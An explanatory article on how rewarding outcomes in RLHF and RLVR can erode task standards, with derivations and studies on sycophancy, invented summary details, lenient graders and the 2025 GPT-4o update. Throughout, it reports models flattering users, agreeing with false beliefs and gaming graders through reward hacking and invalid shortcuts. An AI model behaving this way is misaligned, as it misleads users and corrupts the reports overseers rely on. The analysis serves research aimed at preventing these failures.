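# When Training on Outcomes Erodes a Task's Own Standards of Correctness

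## What is a task's own standard of correctness, and what is an outcome signal?

Some tasks have their own standard of correctness. A summary should be faithful to its source, a description accurate, and a proof valid. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do a lot of this work. Developers train them partly by reward. The model produces an answer, a person or a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score often measures something other than the task's own standard, such as whether a user liked the answer.

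Suppose a journalist reports that a town council has voted to close a bridge for repairs in March. One summary of the article gives the vote and the date. A second summary adds that the repairs will cost £2 million. The article gave no cost and the model made it up, so the second summary is worse, but someone who hasn't read the article may well prefer it because it seems to contain more news.

A task's internal standard is the norm that determines whether a piece of work counts as a good instance of that task. A reader's preference is different from this standard. If a developer rewards a model for producing work that readers prefer, the preference becomes an outcome signal, a training reward that depends on what an output brings about (approval, a sale, a passed check) and not on whether the output meets the internal standard.

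*Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) reports a result close to the bridge case. The researchers trained models to write summaries that stick to their sources, then compared these with summaries from models trained to match human preferences. The summaries from the preference-matched models scored lower on an automatic measure of source support, yet the more faithful summaries won only 39% to 43% of the head-to-head comparisons, mostly because the others had more detail. ChatGPT judged the comparisons, so the result is only indirect evidence about human readers.

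### How success and correctness come apart

A summary is faithful if the source supports everything in it and it distorts nothing essential. Even a true sentence makes a summary unfaithful if the source doesn't support it. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had people check unsupported content in machine-written summaries against Wikipedia and Google. Some of it was true, and 7.8% of one system's summaries were unfaithful but factual. Other content was invented, such as a Conservative MP named Zac Goldwin who supposedly tried to become Labour's candidate for mayor of London.

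How much a writer may add also depends on the assignment. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) compared human and machine summaries on five collections of documents. They told the models not to include any information absent from the source for four of the collections, but invited explanations of technical terms for the fifth, on science news. An internal standard therefore has to be spelled out before anyone can measure work against it.

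A faithful summary can still score poorly on the outcome signal. For years researchers scored summaries with ROUGE, which counts how many words a summary shares with a human-written reference summary. Some of those references contain claims their sources don't support, and a model that leaves such claims out can lose points. When Ye and colleagues retrained BART, an older summarisation model, on news articles, its score for source support rose from 61.9 to 86.6 while its ROUGE score fell from 36.4 to 33.9. Leaving out unsupported claims may not explain the whole drop, but a developer who rewarded ROUGE would have discouraged the improvement in source support.

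Similarly, the most accurate product description may not be the one that sells best. Suppose a shop asks a model to describe a jacket that resists light rain, and rewards it for sales. Calling the jacket "waterproof" would be false, but it may sell more jackets than the accurate "water-resistant", at least until customers start returning them.

The standard for a proof is validity, which means that each step must follow from what comes before it. A student can make two mistakes that cancel out and still reach the number in the answer key, so a check of the final answer passes an invalid proof. Another student argues correctly throughout but ends with 1/√2 where the key has √2/2, and a crude program that compares the two strings marks the work wrong. Outcomes and standards often agree, since plenty of faithful summaries please their readers and most valid derivations end in the right number.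 When they disagree, the wrong piece of work gets the higher reward.

### Candy and chess

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre drew a similar distinction in *The Nature of the Virtues* (1981), an excerpt from his book *After Virtue*. He imagined teaching chess to a bright seven-year-old who doesn't particularly want to learn the game but badly wants candy. The adult offers 50 cents' worth of candy for a weekly game and another 50 cents' worth for a win, and plays so that winning is hard but possible. The child now plays to win. But while candy is the only reason to play, MacIntyre argued, the child has "no reason not to cheat and every reason to cheat", provided the cheating succeeds. He hoped that the child would in time come to care about what chess itself offers, such as analytical skill and strategic imagination. A child who cheated then would be cheating himself or herself out of those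 benefits.

MacIntyre called the candy an external good, along with the prestige, status and money that adults can win at chess. People can always get such goods in some other way. The internal goods of chess exist only in chess or a very similar game, and people learn to recognise them by playing. He added that people without the relevant experience are incompetent judges of internal goods, which would be a problem for anyone who pays non-experts to grade a model's work.

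The comparison has limits. MacIntyre was writing about practices, by which he meant complex cooperative activities with standards of excellence and a history, and he counted architecture as one but not bricklaying. The historian's work qualifies, but condensing a news story might not. An internal standard also requires less than an internal good, because a summary can be faithful even if its writer gains nothing from writing it. And a model in training needn't want reward the way a child wants candy. But the incentive has the same structure. If cheating also earns the candy, the candy gives the child a reason to follow the rules of chess only so far as the adult catches cheating. The Gradient's *After Orthogonality*, an essay that applies the idea of practices to AI, goes further and distinguishes acting by a practice's own criteria from aiming at results that satisfy them.

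### How reward trains a model

Researchers call the model being trained the policy and treat it as a probability distribution over outputs for each input. Given the bridge article, for example, some summaries are likely and others are rare. In each round of training, the policy produces outputs and a grader gives each one a number, called the reward. The grader can be a person, a learned model, a rule or a program. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make outputs with high rewards more probable. Developers usually add a term that keeps the policy close to where it started, but the reward is otherwise the only feedback that training uses. If the grader gives a high reward to a summary with the invented £2 million, summaries with invented figures become more common.

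In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a model of human judgments. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to answer questions. They then record which of several answers to the same prompt people prefer, and train a reward model to predict those preferences. Finally, they have the language model write answers, score them with the reward model, and reinforce the ones that score well.

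The usual way to fit a reward model is the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns two scores into a probability. For a prompt $x$ and two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$,

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big),$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. It follows that the comparisons teach the reward model which of two answers people like better, and not whether either is correct. Lambert makes the practical version of this point: the answer that people choose is often not a correct one, only better than the alternatives on offer. When both summaries of an article contain an invented claim, one of them still wins.

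For some tasks this is not a defect. Lambert contrasts two poems about an optimistic goldfish, which nobody could grade against an answer key, with the question of who is president of the United States. Developers adopted RLHF because much of what people want from a model, like the poems, has no answer key. Faithfulness falls between the two examples. There is usually a right answer about whether a source supports a claim, but finding it requires going back to read the source.

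Developers can drop the reward model when a program can check the result. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the grader might compare a final answer with a key or run a piece of code against tests. Lambert and his colleagues coined the name in late 2024 for their Tülu 3 models, and the Chinese company DeepSeek made the method famous soon afterwards with its R1 model. Checking the final answer is enough to apply the standard for a sum, but the standard for a proof applies to the steps, and the check usually covers only the last line. Developers can also reward the steps, which is called process supervision.

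So whether RLHF or RLVR uses an outcome signal depends on what the grader responds to. A reward model that checked every sentence of a summary against the article would reward meeting the task's own standard, and a program that counted clicks would reward an outcome.

### The standard, the judge and the reward

For an input $x$ and an output $y$, let $S(x, y)$ record whether the output meets the internal standard, $H(x, y)$ how a human judge rates it, and $R(x, y)$ how much reward it earns in training. For the longer bridge summary, $S$ is a fail and $H$ is high. $R$ depends on what the reward model learned from its examples, which might be as crude as giving higher rewards to outputs that contain figures. Training pushes $R$ up. The human rating influences the policy only to the extent that it shaped $R$, and the standard influences the policy only to the extent that it shaped the rating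 or the check.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, describes the risk. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) states it as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The law does not specify how far or how fast a measure gets worse, which depends on how much $S$, $H$ and $R$ differ to begin with and how easily a policy can find outputs on which they disagree.

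People's overall ratings of an output can depend surprisingly little on whether it meets the task's own standard. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to mark ten kinds of error in model outputs and a separate group to rate the same outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Refusing to answer lowered ratings the most, far more than factual errors or misrepresentations of the material in the request. Asking people directly about errors didn't fully solve the problem, because the crowdworkers caught fewer errors than the researchers did and missed more when the text sounded assertive. The models tested are now old, and how much each kind of error affects ratings may well differ for current ones.

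By contrast, a newer comparison by Liu and colleagues found that people preferred the more faithful summaries overall. They ranked human-written summaries above those of each model 66% to 90% of the time. They rated the human summaries more faithful, but rated those by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 more coherent. The human summaries were also more informative, so we can't tell from the ranking how much faithfulness alone mattered.

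The step from $H$ to $R$ adds errors of its own. Gehrmann gave several language models the instructions that human annotators had used to decide whether an article supports a summary. The models matched the human labels 70% to 74% of the time, about as often as the human annotators agreed with each other (73%). The agreement between models is more worrying for training. Two of the strongest, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with each other on 89% of cases, which Gehrmann took as a sign that they rely on similar features of the text. If so, adding a second model as a grader may correct fewer errors than one would hope.

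The gap between human labels and the standard also varies a lot, even within a single task. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, started from the strict rule that one unsupported sentence makes a whole summary unfaithful. Under that rule the longer bridge summary, with sentence scores of 1, 1 and 0, gets the minimum, 0. An annotator who goes by general impression acts more as if averaging the scores, which gives 0.67, and passes the summary. To see which rule people follow, they had five language models judge each sentence in four collections of summaries that people had already labelled as wholes. In two collections, the human labels tracked the average better than the minimum whichever model did the judging. In the other two, this held for three of the five models.

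They then counted the summaries that people had passed as faithful even though all five models flagged at least one sentence as unsupported. The share was 2% in one collection of news summaries, 7% and 14% in two others, and 40% in the last. A human reviewer checked a sample and confirmed that 61 of the 78 flagged sentences were unsupported. Training on labels from the first collection would reward something fairly close to faithfulness, while training on labels from the last would quite often reward a summary that makes a claim its source doesn't support.

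## How can rewarding an outcome weaken a standard?

How much harm a flawed reward does depends on how far training moves the model towards the behavior it rewards. A term in the training objective limits how far the model moves from where it started, so that it doesn't lose abilities it already has. A short formula describes the resulting compromise between earning reward and staying close to the starting model, and shows that the same kind of training can weaken or strengthen a standard.

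### Reward as a reweighting of the starting policy

Let $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the starting policy gives output $y$ for input $x$. Training looks for the new policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

The first term is the average reward, and the second is a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ over the new policy's outputs, and it equals zero when the two policies are identical. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily the divergence is penalized.

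At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one output to another can't improve the total. This means that $R(x,y) - \beta \log(\pi/\pi_0)$ must have the same value for every output. Rearranging gives

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes the full derivation and describes the result as an exponential tilt of the starting policy.

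If one output earns $\beta$ more reward than another, training multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by $e$, or about 2.7. The smaller $\beta$ is, the further a given difference in reward moves the policy from where it started.

Suppose a user writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The starting model agrees 20% of the time and otherwise corrects the user, so the odds of agreement are 1 to 4. The grader rewards agreement with 1.0 and correction with 0.5. At $\beta = 0.25$, this gap of 0.5 multiplies the odds by $e^{0.5/0.25}$, about 7.4, and agreement rises to 65%. At $\beta = 0.1$, the multiplier is about 148 and agreement rises to 97%. If we swap the two rewards, the same training makes the model more accurate.

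| $\beta$ | Agreement after training, if agreeing earns more | Agreement after training, if correcting earns more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 13% |
| 0.25 | 65% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 97% | 0.2% |

The formula describes an ideal end point, whereas real training takes a limited number of small steps. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) notes that developers who use RLVR often apply little or no KL penalty. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the ideal policy puts all its probability on the outputs with the highest reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this pressure to maximising average reward. On that account, the KL penalty only pushes against the collapse, and developers have to tune it carefully.

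### From raters' preferences to a more agreeable model

The example assumed that agreement earns more. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens in RLHF and what follows from it. Let $A(x,y)$ be 1 if an answer agrees with a user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. They proved that training changes the rate of agreement by

$$\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\big(A(x,y),\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}\big).$$

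(They write $\beta$ for what is $1/\beta$ here.) Agreement increases exactly when this covariance is positive, that is, when agreeing answers get more weight on average than the others. The covariance depends only on the starting policy and the reward, so a developer could in principle estimate the direction of the change before training by sampling and scoring some answers.

Since $A$ is either 0 or 1, the change also equals $p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)/Z(x)$, where $p$ is the starting rate of agreement, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average weights $e^{R/\beta}$ of agreeing and correcting answers. In the Sydney example at $\beta = 0.25$, the change is $0.16 \times (54.6 - 7.4)/16.8$, or 0.45, which takes agreement from 20% to 65%. Because of the factor $p(1-p)$, a model that agreed only once in 1,000 answers would still agree less than 1% of the time after the same training.

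When optimisation is weak (a large $\beta$), the condition simplifies, and agreement increases if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections. Under stronger optimisation, comparing averages can give the wrong prediction, because the exponential gives enormous weight to rare, very high scores. Shapira and colleagues constructed a counterexample, which we illustrate with our own numbers. Suppose every agreeing answer earns 1, while corrections earn 2 one time in ten and otherwise 0. Agreeing answers then average 1 and corrections 0.2, and at $\beta = 1$ agreement rises from 20% to 29%. At $\beta = 0.25$, the few corrections that earn 2 get most of the weight, and agreement falls to 4%. The reverse can also happen, so strong optimisation isn't necessarily safe even when the reward model scores accurate answers higher on average.

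The gap in reward can come from the people who compare answers, and only their comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one affect it. For each such pair, raters choose the agreeing answer with some probability $P$, which has log-odds $\log(P/(1-P))$. If the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula and the developer has unlimited data, the average of these log-odds over pairs equals the gap between the mean rewards. The gap of 0.5 in the Sydney example corresponds to raters who choose the agreeing answer 62% of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$, even this fairly mild preference produces a model that almost always agrees.

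However, the learned reward may not favour agreement on average, even if raters usually prefer it. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Raters still choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds is slightly negative, so the learned reward favours correction. If the raters' choices don't fit the formula, the average log-odds must be large enough to outweigh the reward model's errors to guarantee that the learned reward favours agreement.

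Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might prefer answers that agree with the user because those answers seem more supportive, or because the rater shares the user's mistake. If shared mistakes matter much, the bias should be stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. They did not test this conjecture.

They tested how often public reward models favour agreement. The prompts came from SycophancyEval, where a user either adds an opinion to a factual question or challenges the model's first answer. They sampled 128 answers per prompt, half with instructions to support the user and half with instructions to be accurate. They scored the answers with reward models built on DeBERTa-v3, OpenLLaMA-3B and Beaver-7B, which range from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average.

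To see whether this gap predicts behaviour, they used best-of-N selection, which samples several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. Selection can have a large effect. For example, if a model agreed 20% of the time and every agreeing answer outscored every correction, the best of four answers would agree 59% of the time. They sampled from a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters that had not been through RLHF. Larger samples made the selected answers more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model scored agreement higher, and less sycophantic where it scored correction higher. The version of the model trained with RLHF was also more sycophantic.

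The evidence for the direction of the effect under selection is good, but the evidence about training is weaker because it comes from one pair of models, and the reward models are much smaller than those many companies use. The 30% to 40% figure is also uncertain, because the two instructions may have produced different writing styles as well as different opinions, and a reward model could have responded to the style. Not every prompt contained a false belief, either. One asked for the model's favourite colour and suggested blue.

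Shapira and colleagues also derived a remedy, which is to subtract a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \beta \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}.$$

In the Sydney example, $\lambda$ is 0.5, exactly the gap between the rewards, and agreement stays at 20%. Among all policies that agree no more often than the starting one, this penalty gives the policy closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced. It doesn't remove the starting policy's existing sycophancy. The paper doesn't include training a model with the penalty, but it cites earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

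This penalty is difficult to apply in practice because it requires a detector that recognises agreement with false beliefs, and training will also exploit the detector's mistakes. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers penalised the kinds of reward hacking they could detect, and the policies ended up with high rates of the kinds the researchers couldn't detect.

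### Shortcuts that earn the same reward

Training can also weaken a standard even when violating it earns no extra reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a well-known agent that researchers trained to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. Both behaviours earned the same reward in training, so the reward did not favour the intended one.

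Under the formula above, two outputs with equal rewards keep their original relative probabilities. Suppose a model answers a maths problem with a valid derivation 10% of the time, reaches the right answer by invalid reasoning 30% of the time, and gets the wrong answer otherwise. A grader that checks only the final answer rewards the first two equally. Strong training removes the wrong answers, leaving 25% valid derivations and 75% right answers reached by invalid reasoning. Both have become 2.5 times as common, so the share of right answers with valid reasoning is still 25%.

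Without a KL penalty, the result can be worse. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm that generates several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In their mathematical model, the rewarded route that starts out most likely eventually takes over, even if other routes receive the same reward, because training samples and reinforces it more often, which makes it likelier still. Rad and colleagues treat the competing rewarded routes as correct solutions, but the dynamics depend only on the reward, so in the maths example they would drive out the valid derivations and leave right answers with invalid reasoning. If valid derivations had started at 30% and invalid ones at 10%, the valid ones would have taken over instead.

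Researchers still disagree about how much of this happens in practice. *Wrong the Same Way* contrasts two views. One is that a trained model merely inherits the accepted errors of its starting model, as the ideal formula predicts when accepted errors and correct answers earn equal rewards. The other is that training amplifies those errors. Real models use the same parameters for every prompt, so reinforcing a behaviour on one prompt also changes the answers to others, which can either suppress accepted errors or spread them.

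In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) show such a spread with a grader that made no mistakes. They trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, and the model earned a reward only if its own answer was correct. The share of correct suggestions ranged from 10% to 90% across training runs. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. Models trained with suggestions that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or with no suggestions, did not.

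A model that can't do the sum probably copies the suggestion because this gets more reward than guessing, provided the suggestion is right often enough. With four options, a suggestion that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess, while one that is right half the time is twice as good. Training rewarded only correct answers, but it rewarded them equally whether the model worked them out or copied them.

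Soubki and colleagues describe such changes with a version of the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let $s$ be an output's score on some trait, and let $\omega$ be the output's probability after an update divided by its probability before. If each output's score stays fixed, the average score changes by $\mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$. Setting $\omega = e^{R/\beta}/Z$ gives the covariance that Shapira and colleagues derived, but the equation holds for any update, with or without a KL penalty. In the arithmetic experiment, the estimates came within 0.033 of the measured changes. The equation explains each change by comparing the model before and after an update, so it can't forecast a whole training run.

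### Does outcome training suppress reasoning?

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* that rewarding outcomes biases models towards shortcuts and suppresses the reasoning that would solve the problem in general. They divide the information in a problem into a causal feature $C$ (the logical structure that leads to the answer) and a shortcut, here $Q$ (such as a telltale word or the length of the question). Their argument rests on two assumptions. The first is that, in the training data, $Q$ predicts the reward $R$ so well that $C$ adds no further information, or $R \perp C \mid Q$. The second is that $Q$ is much easier to learn than $C$, where a feature's difficulty is the smallest number of examples a randomly initialised model needs to learn it.

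Given these assumptions, a model can earn nearly full reward by using $Q$ alone. Chen and colleagues argue that training will tend to find this solution because it is easier. They also derive a lower bound of $(1-\eta)\delta$ on the model's error on new kinds of problem, where $\eta$ is the share of these problems on which the shortcut works and $\delta$ is the minimum average error on the rest. If the shortcut works on 70% of problems and the error on the others is at least 0.5, the overall error is at least 0.15, no matter how many more examples of the old kind the developer adds. Rewarding the steps should help because a shortcut that predicts the answer can't produce a valid derivation.

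The conclusion is plausible where the assumptions hold, but it depends heavily on them. The first part of the proof shows that a shortcut solution exists. The claim that training prefers this shortcut rests on a general tendency of neural networks to learn easy features first, which the paper assumes and does not derive for reinforcement learning. The error bound also rests on an assumption, that the model already relies on the shortcut. In practice, developers start reinforcement learning from a pretrained model, which may already reason well. The valid route could then be the easier one to reinforce.

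The experiment doesn't fit the assumptions very well either. Chen and colleagues compared outcome training with process supervision on Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. They tested the models on 472 maths problems, first with ordinary rules and then with an altered rule in the prompt, such as doing addition before multiplication. When the rule changed, accuracy fell by 24 to 36 percentage points with outcome training and by 8 to 11 points with process supervision. For Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy under the altered rules was 44% after outcome training and 73% after process supervision.

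This large difference does suggest that rewarding steps makes models better at applying an unfamiliar rule. But the "shortcut" in the experiment was the ordinary order of operations, which is the correct rule for ordinary problems. Knowing it doesn't predict whether a model will solve a hard problem, so it can't make the rest of the reasoning irrelevant to the reward. Chen and colleagues also treat this rule as needing almost no learning because the models already know it from pretraining, but their definition measures difficulty from a random start.

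Most importantly, the comparison has no untrained baseline. If Qwen2.5-7B solved 60% of the altered problems before training, outcome rewards damaged its reasoning, but if it solved 40%, they helped a little and process supervision helped much more. The analysis of the models' internal activations also lacks this baseline. It could detect the causal feature after process supervision but hardly at all after outcome training. The results support rewarding steps over rewarding answers alone, but they don't show whether outcome training eroded anything.

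### Conditions for erosion

Outcome training is likely to erode a standard when the grader misses some violations, the model produces those violations often enough for training to reinforce them, and violating the standard in those ways is easier or earns more reward than meeting it.

Random grading mistakes usually aren't enough to weaken a standard. Rad and colleagues compare the shares of right and wrong answers that a grader passes. If it passes 70% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, wrong answers still become rarer, but more slowly than with a perfect grader. They become more common if the grader passes a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python code with artificially noisy rewards, accuracy rose or fell as this rule predicts. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on faulty graders, adds that random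 errors sometimes lower final accuracy as well as slowing improvement.

Systematic leniency is more dangerous than random error, because a good average can hide a loophole. A grader might reject nearly all wrong answers but accept one kind every time. In one experiment described in *Checking the Checkers*, training on maths problems with a judge model collapsed in five of ten runs, and 88% of the wrongly accepted outputs were empty. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) similarly reports that noise diluted the training signal, while an overly lenient grader reduced the true reward in every replication run, significantly in most.

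A stronger grader can reduce reward hacking but may not eliminate it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares training with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, on medical and science questions. With the weak grader, the training reward rose sharply, while scores from a panel of reference graders rose much less and levelled off. With the stronger grader, the two stayed close, but the panel still rejected 15% to 28% of the rubric points that the stronger grader had newly credited.

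Training can reinforce only what the model produces, so it matters how often a violation occurs. Each run in the arithmetic experiment by Soubki and colleagues used 12,800 sampled answers, so a shortcut that appeared in one of every 10,000 answers would have occurred about once per run. A loophole that the model never exploits does no harm, but the model may exploit it in a longer run or with more varied prompts.

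Finally, violating the standard has to raise the model's average reward. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are correct, 10% are errors that the grader accepts, and 30% are errors that it rejects. The average reward is 0.70. If training changes these shares to 50%, 35% and 15%, the reward rises to 0.85 while correctness falls. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) identifies this divergence as the signature of reward hacking and derives conditions under which it occurs. Accepted errors can become more common in this way if they are easier for the model to produce reliably than correct answers. A model that already does arithmetic well has much less to gain from following a suggestion that is right three times in four, so the same reward should favour doing the sum.

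## Does training on human approval make models agreeable or persuasive instead of right?

A model can get approval for a wrong answer by agreeing with what the user already believes, which is sycophancy, or by arguing so well that the user accepts the answer. There is good evidence that training on approval can encourage sycophancy, although the size and even the direction of the effect depend on whose approval is used. The evidence that such training teaches models to persuade comes mostly from one experiment, whose design other researchers have strongly criticised.

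### What early preference data rewarded

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five chat assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and found sycophancy in all of them. When a user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Llama 2's accuracy fell by as much as 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. These models are long out of date, but the researchers also examined the data and the reward model behind such assistants, which is more informative about the cause.

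"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" analysed 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers hired by Anthropic chose the more helpful of two responses. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. A regression then estimated how much each feature affected a response's chance of being chosen when the others stayed the same. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors. But no single feature changed that chance by more than about six percentage points, and the crowdworkers favoured truthful responses too.

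Sharma and colleagues next examined the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They collected 266 common misconceptions and compared the scores it gave to answers that agreed with each one and answers that corrected it. When the correction only said that the user was wrong, the sycophantic answer scored higher 95% of the time. When the correction also explained why, it usually scored higher, though on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. The test was deliberately tough, because a similar reward model had picked each sycophantic answer as the best of 4,096 attempts. Ordinary sycophantic answers would presumably outscore corrections less often.

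Crowdworkers who compared the same kinds of answers tended to prefer the helpful corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They couldn't look anything up online. They also didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, so the result is weak evidence of how a mistaken user would react to being corrected.

Optimising against the reward model had mixed effects. Best-of-N selection with up to 32 samples made answers less likely to adopt a user's wrong suggestion or repeat a user's mistake, but during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model became more likely to repeat mistakes and tailor its feedback to the user's tastes. One would expect mixed results if agreement increases only when agreeing answers get more weight on average than correcting ones, because which answers get more weight can vary with the type of prompt and the starting model. The model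 was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so earlier training must have contributed.

Sharma and colleagues compared the Claude 2 reward model with an ideal grader that always preferred the truth. They instructed a model to be sycophantic, then used each grader for best-of-N selection from 4,096 answers to each of the hardest misconceptions. About 75% of the answers selected by the reward model were sycophantic, compared with about 25% of those selected by the ideal grader. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, the samples included a truthful answer, but the reward model ranked a sycophantic one above it.

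### Whose approval?

Agreeing with a user is a mistake only when the user is wrong. A reward model that favours agreement may have learned from raters who liked accurate answers to users who were right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tried to separate agreement with users who were right from agreement with users who were wrong. They used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how strongly each response agreed with it, across three sets of human preferences.

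The first was HH-RLHF. The second was Chatbot Arena, a website where users submit a prompt, read answers from two models and vote for one. The third was Community Alignment, for which researchers recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable response, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

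| User's claim | HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | Chatbot Arena (users) | Community Alignment (annotators) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and in all three datasets the two responses were most often equally agreeable. Much of the preference also concerns valid claims, where agreement is appropriate. But Chatbot Arena voters strongly favoured agreement with invalid claims about moral and interpersonal matters, while the Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured disagreement. These data therefore do not support the conclusion that people in general teach models to flatter.

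But a weak preference can have a large effect after training, as in the earlier Sydney example. In HH-RLHF, the preferred response was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, so the more agreeable response was preferred in 59% of the pairs that differed in agreeableness. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.35, which at $\beta = 0.1$ would raise agreement about Sydney from 20% to 90%. Even the much smaller gap in Community Alignment would raise it to 40%.

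This calculation assumes that the reward model gives the same bonus for agreement whether or not the user is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that this could happen when a dataset contains many valid claims. Agreeing with those claims is correct, but a model trained on them can still learn to associate agreement in general with reward. They suggest that developers check the balance of valid and invalid claims before training. They didn't train models on the three datasets, so we don't know how strong the association would be.

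The comparison also bears on how users differ from paid annotators. Annotators follow instructions and usually have no personal stake in the answer, whereas users may be asking about their own arguments, essays or marriages. For low-stakes claims, the gap was 12.5 points among HH-RLHF crowdworkers and 7.8 among Chatbot Arena voters. For high-stakes claims, it fell to 2.9 among the crowdworkers and rose to 16.3 among the voters. This fits the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. However, the datasets also differ in topics, models and instructions, and over all claims the crowdworkers favoured agreement slightly more than the voters did.

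Using a language model instead of people as the grader doesn't necessarily remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. For social harmony, Claude wrote that the grader should reward responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, with graders that emphasised either one of 20 such values or its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for those trained to show the opposites and 37.9% for those trained with a neutral grader.

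All 20 pairs differed in the same direction, and the average gap grew throughout training, from 0.3 points at step 10 to 3 points at the end. But the researchers had chosen these values because they seemed likely to have this effect. With 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went both ways. The experiment shows that kind-sounding instructions can reward models for failing to correct people, though the effect here was small.

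### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a real product involved users' approval. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

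OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

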